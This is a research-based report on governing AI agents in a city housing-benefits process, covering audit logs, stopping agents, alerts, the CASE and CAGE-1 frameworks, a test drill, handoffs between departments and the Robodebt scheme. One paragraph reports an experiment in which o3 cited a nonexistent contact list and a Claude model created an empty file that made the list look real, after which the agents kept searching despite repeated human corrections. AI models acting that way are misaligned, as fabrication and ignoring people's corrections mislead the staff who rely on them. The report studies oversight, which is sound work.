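### Detailed logs and the surveillance of staff

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisations, and 50 of those described the change as positive. However, 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described people changing information in bulk to meet performance targets and reversing the changes after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, so the survey is a weak guide to how common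 such resistance is.

The approval after nine seconds is useful evidence in the cleaner's case. But if managers started ranking caseworkers by approval time, staff could leave each claim open for a minute before clicking, and nobody could tell from the log who had looked at the claim. The city should use individual entries only to investigate particular decisions, and give managers figures for whole teams.

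### Stopping an agent without losing evidence or service

Shutting down an agent can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The model's working memory on the processor may last less than a single request. The context window, which is all the text the model received, is usually lost when the request ends unless the software saved it. Logs and document stores last longer. The model's weights and training data last longest, but usually only the provider has them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, though they have not yet evaluated their procedure on real investigations.

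The city can avoid most of this conflict by stopping the agent's actions before shutting down its process. The duty officer would first close the agent's connection to the bank and isolate it from other systems. The software would then copy the context, the agent's memory and the document store, and end the process. If the agent is deleting data and isolation does not work, the officer should shut it down at once and accept the loss of evidence. Saving the context routinely makes that loss much smaller.

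An abrupt stop can also interrupt a service that people need. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's authority where full termination would cause significant loss, under terms the parties agree in advance. The city could use this to block cancellations while approved rent payments continue. An order to narrow an agent's authority needs the same signature check as an order to stop.

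### Alerts and limited attention

Every extra alert takes time from reviewers who may already have too many cases. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes a hypothetical IT department in which one agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password. It writes this conclusion to a shared store, other agents lock accounts in response, and staff receive thousands of separate tickets. Each ticket looks plausible, and none shows the common cause.

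The city could group alerts by cause, using the version numbers in its traces. If 300 suspicious refusals all depend on prompt 17, the duty officer needs only one alert, listing the prompt's number and the number of refusals. A caseworker should still open a random sample of the 300, because a different error could go unnoticed in such a large group. Telukunta and colleagues also recommend that the most severe alerts go directly to a senior person.

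### Disclosure of rules and gaming

Organisations often keep decision rules secret for fear that people will game them to get results they should not get. *Strategic Classification* (2015) argued that secrecy is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. It also acknowledged that some systems may need secrecy to perform well.

Secrecy can even increase mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who cannot see the current rule and adapt to a weighted average of earlier ones. In some settings, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and rises as applicants give more weight to old rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. The proof concerns worst cases and assumes a perfect rule exists, so it is evidence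 that secrecy can backfire but not that it usually does.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that officials may cite the risk of gaming to hide poor decisions. Their proposal starts with disclosing error rates and how these differ between groups, which would give little help to people trying to game the system. If the figures were worrying, the organisation would have to explain itself and disclose more, giving different information to different audiences.

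The city should publish the income limit and what counts as income, because honest claimants need both. It could show only an outside auditor the patterns that trigger fraud checks. Checking some claims at random would also help, since nobody can avoid those checks by learning the patterns.

### What 63 public documents disclose

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded how clearly each described various controls:

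| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| Escalation | 7 | 43 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way to dispute an action | 1 | 28 |

Only Alfrink and colleagues' general framework for contestable AI clearly describes a way to dispute an action, and it does not describe a particular agent. The gap between coverage of tools and coverage of disputes is much smaller if partial descriptions count, with 55 documents covering tools and 29 covering disputes. Many documents mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or what staff can undo.

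One person did the main coding, and the researchers chose documents rich in technical detail. People writing a research paper have to explain an agent's tools but have little reason to describe a complaints office. The review therefore measures what the public can learn from such documents, and deployed systems may have unpublished controls. A city choosing a vendor would still have to ask about most of the later rows.

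### CASE and its weakest-link index

The CASE framework divides the governance of agents into four layers: control of each agent, interactions among agents, human oversight, and the engineering that keeps the whole fleet running. Assessors score each layer from 0 to 1 and combine the scores:

Index = 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × average score

In Telukunta and colleagues' example, an organisation scores 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which gives an index of 0.375. Raising the first score by 0.25 increases the index to 0.40, while raising the second by the same amount increases it to 0.55. A plain average would rise equally in both cases.

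The weights are a choice, and the index is not a probability. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give an index of 0.74, but if those scores were the probabilities that each link works, the whole chain would work only about half the time. The index is more useful for deciding what to improve next than for predicting failures.

Telukunta and colleagues emphasise interactions because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs and 30 agents form 435, while the number of caseworkers may not change at all. The framework's three studies produced these results:

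- Of 62 documented failures, 52 were primarily failures in the control of a single agent, but 51 involved more than one layer.
- Of 22 software tools for managing agents, none fully covered interactions among agents and three did so partly.
- All 35 publicly described deployments fell into the lowest of five maturity levels, and none showed evidence of controls on interactions.

The people who designed the framework's categories also supervised the coding. Two AI models coded the failures, and Telukunta settled their disagreements. The models agreed fairly well on the main layer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, but poorly on the additional layers. On average, both models named only 17% of the additional layers that either named. The finding that 82% of failures involved several layers depends on these additional codes, so it is much less certain than it looks.

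Anything a company had not published counted as missing in the deployment scores, and 28 of the 35 deployments received identical scores. The identical scores may reflect companies' disclosures more than their practices.

### How CAGE-1 differs

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether a particular agent is ready for use, whereas CASE assesses an organisation's whole fleet. CAGE-1 rates the agent from level 0 (uncontrolled) to level 4 (enforced, monitored and replayable) on 12 dimensions, including authority, memory, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. High-risk dimensions should reach at least level 3 before release, so a good score elsewhere cannot compensate for a low score on one of them.

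The framework's main requirement is proof, before an action takes effect, that the agent has the authority and evidence for it. In Sure's example, an agent prepares a $75,000 payment, but company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The software holds the payment and records why. Testers then add the approval and replay the request to confirm that the payment goes through.

Sure's cases are illustrations, and *CAGE-1* reports no field test. Neither framework separately scores affected people's right to challenge a decision. The benefits office could score well on both even if the cleaner had no way to object, so it would need to add its own test of contestability.

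### An end-to-end drill

The city could test all five properties together on a copy of its claims system with a simulated bank. Testers would give the intake agent a faulty prompt that makes it read monthly pay as weekly on one payslip layout. They would mix 100 affected claims, all of which should succeed, into 1,900 ordinary ones. Caseworkers would use their normal screens without knowing what the fault was.

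If the early controls work well, few mistakes will remain to test the later ones. Testers should therefore send another 20 wrong refusals directly to the payments agent and let those cancellations go through. They would check the results in this order, with pass marks that are only examples:

| Order | Property | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traceability | Every cancellation at the simulated bank has a complete trace, and staff can find 19 of 20 from the bank's reference within an hour |
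| 2 | Visibility | Within 15 minutes of the first misreading, one grouped alert identifies the faulty prompt and its owner |
| 3 | Escalation | At least 95 of the 100 claims reach a caseworker with the payslip before any cancellation, and caseworkers correct at least 80 |
| 4 | Interruptibility | Cancellations halt within 30 seconds of the order, approved rent still goes out, and the software saves the agent's context |
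| 5 | Contestability | One of the 20 claimants objects and gets the full amount back within five working days, and staff find and repair the other 19 within ten |

Traceability comes first because testers use the logs to time the other steps, and missing entries would make those times unreliable. The remaining checks follow the order of events, so that testers do not blame a slow stop for a late alert. Testers should also give an exported trace to a colleague outside the project and see whether that person can identify the claimant.

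If the software normally escalates 5% of claims, the planted errors would roughly double the caseworkers' queue for the day, so the drill would also test whether they still read the payslips when busy. Finally, testers should count how many of the 100 claimants would have lost money. That count measures the early controls together, so testers don't need to multiply separate rates or assume the controls are independent.

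All 100 claims share one fault, so together they test the city's response to a new problem only once. Telukunta and colleagues report that on their own platforms, stops and rollbacks stayed reliable only when staff practised them. After repairing any weakness, the city should repeat the drill with the same fault and then with a different one, such as an outdated income rule or a missing approval.

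## Deployments that span several departments

The end-to-end drill assumes someone can halt the payments agent, open the intake agent's logs and repair a decision by the eligibility agent. In the city, these powers belong to three departments. Customer service owns the intake agent and stores the payslip, but has no legal power to decide who gets housing support. Benefits has that power, but its caseworkers may not be able to log in to the system that stores the payslip. Finance can hold a transfer but cannot change the decision behind it.

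Each department also keeps its own logs, issues its own credentials and handles its own complaints. The cleaner might have to ask customer service to correct the wage, the benefits department to reverse the refusal and finance to refund a late fee.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the rules that all the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, but none of them controls the whole system. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents under no common authority. A division or even a team counts as an organisation if it governs its own agents, so the city can be a single legal body and still have a federated system. In practice, the system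 is federated if no one in the city can stop all three agents and read all three logs without another department's permission.

Direct evidence about such systems is scarce. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026, they had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. The best-documented failure across departments, Australia's Robodebt scheme, involved much older technology.

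### Many hands and algorithmic supply chains

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that when many people contribute to a computer system, it becomes hard to tell who is morally responsible for the harm it causes. This is the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes responsibility and fault even harder to establish.

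Several parties contributed to the cleaner's refusal, and each can truthfully attribute part of it to someone else. A vendor built the intake agent, customer service chose its settings, and someone in benefits decided that the eligibility agent did not need access to the payslip. A caseworker approved the cancellation, and finance's agent carried it out.

Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's account with one by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee. The forum can question and judge the actor and may impose sanctions. An organisation therefore has to decide who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A person can be designated as accountable because of their position alone, even if they did not cause the harm.

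This lets the city answer the cleaner before it has worked out whose fault the refusal was. The city could make the head of benefits answerable to the city council for every wrongful refusal, whichever department's agent made the mistake. But the head of benefits would need the power to demand logs from customer service and to halt finance's agent, or they would be blamed for mistakes they could not investigate or stop.

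In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended this kind of analysis from people to organisations, using the term "algorithmic supply chain". According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), their definition covers flows in which several actors contribute to the production, deployment, use and functioning of an AI technology. Actors in such a chain tend to accept responsibility only for the components they control directly, and may ignore harm elsewhere.

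They may also be unable to see the harm. *Position is Power* (2025) uses the term "accountability horizon" for each actor's limited view of its own supply chain. Its example is system prompts, the standing instructions that several organisations can each add to a language model without knowing what the others wrote. The intake agent's vendor might tell the model never to leave the pay period blank, while customer service tells it that most cleaners are paid weekly. Either instruction might be harmless alone, but together they make the cleaner's error more likely.

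*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may keep a known risk confidential, or may not know it has created one. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. In the cleaner's case, customer service contributed most. Finance had the last chance to prevent the loss but knew nothing about the payslip. Benefits could have noticed the jump in income, so it arguably bears a large share of the responsibility even though its agent applied the rules correctly.

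Dividing the blame among departments does not restore the rent, however. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) criticises earlier work for concentrating on how to allocate liability, and examines how arrangements between organisations help or block redress. For the city, that means following the claim from one department to the next.

### The benefits claim at each handoff

Suppose each department set up its own agent and nobody agreed on shared rules. The cleaner's claim then passes through five handoffs:

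| Handoff | Who can see it | Who may stop it | Who receives an escalation | How the trace identifier travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent to eligibility agent | Customer service sees the payslip, benefits only the finished file | Customer service | A customer service clerk, who cannot decide claims | As a field in the file |
| Eligibility agent to caseworker | Benefits | The caseworker | The caseworker | On the approval screen, which must save it with the answer |
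| Caseworker to payments agent | Benefits sees the approval, finance the instruction | Finance | A finance clerk, who cannot correct a wage | In the instruction to cancel |
| Payments agent to bank | Finance and the bank | Finance, until the bank acts | Finance's duty officer | In the payment reference |
| Payments agent to the system that writes the letter | Customer service | Customer service, until the letter goes out | A customer service clerk | As a reference number on the letter |

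Only the caseworker has the legal power to correct the decision, but the caseworker cannot see the payslip. Escalations from the first and third handoffs go to people who can do little about them. The city should route each escalation according to the question to be answered, so that any doubt about income goes to the benefits department, even if the finance department's software flagged it.

The cleaner should be able to appeal in one place. Customer service could accept every objection, whether it concerns the wage, the refusal or a late fee, and pass it to a reviewer with access to all three sets of records. The reference number on the letter makes this possible, provided it has survived the earlier handoffs. If each of the five keeps the identifier 95% of the time, the share of traces that arrive whole is:

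0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If losses at each handoff are independent, about 77% of traces would be complete, so on a day with 2,000 claims, about 450 would have a gap. For 95% to be complete, each handoff would have to keep the identifier about 99% of the time. If the losses are not independent, the share of complete traces could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

A nightly count on both sides of each handoff would show where identifiers disappear. If customer service sent 2,000 files and benefits received 1,900 with an identifier, the first handoff needs repair. The receiving software could also reject any file without an identifier. Staff would then notice the missing identifier because the file is delayed, and somebody would have to clear the rejected files before rent is due.

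Two departments can interpret the same record differently even when its identifier is intact. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "authorised" can have different operational meanings on each side of a handoff. In benefits, "approved" might mean that a caseworker agrees with the assessment, while finance's agent takes it as permission to cancel the transfer today. The departments need a shared definition for every field that triggers an action. The income field should also include the original amount and pay period, and a link to the payslip, alongside the converted €3,900.

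Mistakes can also look more reliable after a handoff. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment from mid-2025 in which four AI agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude model to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Similarly, in the city, a wage that looks doubtful in customer service reaches benefits as a plain number and finance as an instruction.

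The payments agent should therefore check its authority at the moment it acts. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it commits to more than the company now allows. Similarly, the benefits department might withdraw the cleaner's refusal at noon while finance's agent still holds that morning's approval. Querying the benefits system again before each cancellation would prevent this.

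To support investigations, Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign its own segment of a shared log and that a common identity system link every agent to someone answerable for it. With this log, no department could quietly replace its account once a dispute begins.

### Robodebt and the warnings that did not travel

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received social security. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reported in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the inquiry's overview. Robodebt was rule-based automation and did not use machine learning. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun calls it "not technically an AI system". It is still relevant to AI agents because most of what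 went wrong happened between institutions.

The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and had its own lawyers. The tax office supplied the income that employers had reported for each financial year, but social security law set benefits according to what a person earned in each fortnight. If the person did not explain a difference between the two sets of figures, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

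Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$13,000 in total, and then lost their job and claimed benefits. The software would spread that total over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. The person had truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights without work, but the software would count A$500 of undeclared pay in each and calculate a debt. Like the cleaner's intake agent, it assigned real earnings to the wrong period.

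Before Robodebt, DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. Recipients now had to disprove a debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. DHS left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

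People inside and outside the government identified the problem repeatedly:

| Warning | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014: DSS lawyers advise that averaging may conflict with the law | DSS. In February 2015, DHS told two ministers that the law would have to change | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging and said no legislation was needed |
| 2015: only about 40% of people in the pilots make contact | DHS | DHS launched the online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
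| Early 2017: the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether averaging is legal | DSS and DHS | DSS first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation |
| From 2017: tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | DHS | DHS dealt with the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018: outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible | DSS | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |

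The Ombudsman's April 2017 report found that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited it as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman had based this finding partly on material the departments supplied, so what they presented as independent support rested partly on their own assurances.

As with the repeated nursing home appeals, the tribunal rulings corrected individual cases and left the fault in place. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the inquiry's count of at least 424 tribunal cases on averaging. DHS was supposed to refer rulings on significant legal questions to DSS, which could have appealed. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public.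 DHS did not appeal. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two court cases and advice from the Solicitor-General. This was two years and eight months after the first of five rulings by the tribunal member Terry Carney that the scheme was unlawful.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme was meant to save money but cost the government A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). These sums don't measure people's distress. By January 2017 the media were reporting on people who had first heard of a debt from a debt collector, and on a young man's suicide.

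Divided responsibilities made it easier for warnings to disappear, but they do not fully explain what happened. Both departments knew about the legal problem early on, and the inquiry found "dishonesty and collusion". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that one official had intentionally misled DSS staff in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. A shared trace identifier would not have stopped officials from lying, but direct access to the legal files might have, because the Ombudsman would not have had to rely on what the departments chose to hand over.

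Several of the inquiry's 57 recommendations are about sharing information. They would require the two agencies to share legal advice where their work overlaps, senior officials to be told of significant tribunal rulings, important first-tier decisions to be published, and departments to assist the Ombudsman. The inquiry also recommends that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

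Anyone could have checked Robodebt's central calculation with a pocket calculator, yet the government took about five years after the first legal warning to abandon it. A fault in a language model is harder to demonstrate, so the city has even more reason to decide in advance who must act on a warning from another department.

### The UK's Reference Operating Model

The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has published detailed rules for dividing such responsibilities. Its *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sets out a Reference Operating Model for the public sector with three levels of governance. A strategic board sets the acceptable level of risk, each department's assurance board approves launches, and a service team runs the system from day to day.

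The model also sorts AI uses into four risk tiers:

| Tier | Typical use | If a supplier changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching non-personal content | Notify the owner |
| R2, medium | Drafting, meeting summaries | Repeat the tests and check for new bias |
| R3, high | Eligibility, benefits triage | Pause, revalidate and update the public record |
| R4, critical | Decisions with legal consequences, vulnerable people | Halt until the service passes revalidation and its senior owner signs off |

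Every live service, whatever its tier, needs a named senior owner. It also needs defined and tested routes for override, appeal, fallback and shutdown, each with an owner. Departments may add to these commitments but not remove any.

If the city adopted this model, its effect would depend heavily on what the city counted as one service. Customer service might rate the intake agent R2, because it only turns documents into structured files. If the vendor then replaced the underlying model, customer service would rerun its tests, and the benefits department might never hear about the change. If the city rated the whole process R4, the same replacement would halt all three agents until the process passed its tests again. Rating the whole process is safer for claimants, but only if a basic system keeps paying approved rent during the halt.

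Accuracy floors raise the same issue. The model sets a default minimum of 95% correct outputs for R4. If each of the three agents were 95% accurate and their errors were independent, all three would be correct on about 86% of claims (0.95³). The city should apply the floor to the final decision. Even then, 95% would allow 100 wrong decisions a day out of 2,000, so a benefits office would probably want a higher floor.

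These are all recommendations, and the model gives no figures on how many departments have named an owner, rehearsed a shutdown or paused a service after a supplier's update. It describes current practice as inconsistent, with some teams building too many controls and others too few. It also describes departments that deploy nothing because nobody knows what is good enough, a failure that the critics of Robodebt had less reason to consider. Clear minimum rules might help with both problems, but publishing them does not show that anyone follows them.

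### What 20 deployed systems show

Evidence from working systems is harder to find. For Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, practitioners described 20 AI systems in use and helped to draw a diagram of each workflow. The researchers had expected three levels of human involvement but found four:

- The AI's output is final.
- The AI's output is final in some cases, and a person decides the rest.
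- A person must approve every output.
- A person leads the work and may use the AI's output as part of it.

They also recorded what kind of institutional rule applied, from a developer's own habit to binding regulation.

No single level describes the city's process. A caseworker approves every cancellation, but nobody checks the intake agent's reading of the payslip, so that reading is final in practice. A manager might still describe the whole process as human-approved. A diagram like those in the study would make the unchecked step obvious if all three departments helped to draw it.

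The study cannot show how common good governance is. The researchers recruited through personal networks and online groups, sent more than 80 invitations, and relied on what participants told them. People with a well-run system are probably more willing to discuss it. A practitioner may also know little about what happens to an output in the next department.

### Writing the properties into contracts

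Because the city buys its agents, contracts determine much of what its departments can do. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public bodies often let the vendor decide how people will interact with an AI system. They group the requirements for this interaction into five areas, which cover transparency, human control, users' competence and workload, traceability, and predictable behaviour when the system changes.

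Each principle becomes a requirement and then a clause in the tender. Some clauses set a minimum for every bidder, some help the buyer compare bids, and others define the tests a system must pass before the buyer accepts it. For instance, Abbasi and colleagues suggest requiring that staff be able to override every recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision.

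For a process that crosses departments, the same clauses have to appear in all three contracts:

| Requirement | Clause | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The agent keeps the city's identifier and passes it on | At least 99% of test claims keep it at each handoff |
| Human control | Authorised staff in any of the three departments can halt cancellations | A benefits officer halts finance's agent within 30 seconds |
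| Escalation | The agent sends the source document along with the question | The caseworker can open the payslip from the approval screen |
| Predictability | The vendor announces model changes 20 working days ahead | The city blocks an unannounced test update |

The numbers are only examples. Abbasi and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether such clauses improve the systems that public bodies receive.

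Separate acceptance tests would also miss faults that appear only when the agents work together. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared test environment and an agreement that requires every participant to join in joint tests. The city could hold back part of each vendor's payment until all three agents pass the end-to-end drill. A vendor may object that its payment then depends on a competitor's product, which is reasonable if the shared rules are vague. The city would need to publish the message format first and show which side of a handoff broke that format.

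### Central control or shared minimum rules

One solution is to give a central office control over the whole process. It could read every log, stop every agent and correct a claim without asking three managers. The cleaner would also have one obvious place to complain. But the office's staff would have to understand housing law, document processing and payments well enough to make good decisions quickly, and one mistaken order could affect every claimant.

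Robodebt is weak evidence for centralisation. DHS already ran the process across the whole country, which let it apply one unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people. DSS, the tribunal and the Ombudsman each saw some of the problem from outside, but none of them stopped the scheme. No outside body had both the information and the power, or the will, to halt it.

Leaving each department in charge keeps decisions close to the people who know the work and hold the legal powers. But *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that every organisational boundary brings gaps in documentation and a new opportunity to deflect blame. There is little evidence directly comparing the two arrangements, so any choice between them rests on judgement.

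The city would probably do best to leave control with the departments and have shared minimum rules for whatever crosses a boundary between them. The departments would have to agree on the identifier, the meaning of each field, the stop signal, the deadline for answering an escalation and the duty to report incidents. The benefits department could still choose its own screens and finance its own payment software. The main risk is that a department with a tight budget will treat the minimum as the target. Somebody outside the three departments, such as the audit office, should therefore test the rules and be able to raise the minimum.

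The power to stop should be easier to use than the power to restart. If each department wrongly halted cancellations on 1% of days, independently of the others, cancellations would be off on about 3% of days. As approved rent would still go out, the usual cost would be a few payments that the city later has to reclaim. The city could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who may use it | Who must carry it out | Limit |
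|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one cancellation | Any caseworker or customer service clerk | Finance | Benefits confirms or lifts it within three working days |
| Stop all cancellations | The duty officer of any of the three departments | Finance, at the connection to the bank | Approved rent still goes out |
| Restart | The head of benefits, with the agreement of whoever ordered the stop | Finance | Only after the corrected agents pass a test |
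| Review a refusal | A reviewer outside the three departments | All three supply their records within two working days | Rent continues during the review |
| Correct the income | The reviewer or a benefits caseworker | All three update their copies | The old value stays on record |
| Order back payment and late fees | The reviewer | Finance, within five working days | Finance may question the amount but must pay the undisputed part |
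| Apply a ruling to similar claims | The head of benefits | All three search their records | The audit office receives a copy of every ruling |

The last row deals with the failure that kept Robodebt going after its first tribunal defeats. A department that loses a case has an interest in treating it as an exception, so someone outside the department needs to see how many cases it has lost.

Two departments may still disagree about whether it is safe to restart. The city manager could settle such disputes within one working day, and cancellations would stay off until then. The city should also rehearse having one department stop another's agent, ideally late on a Friday. A benefits officer would order a stop to finance's agent, and the city would time how long it takes to reach someone in finance who will carry it out.
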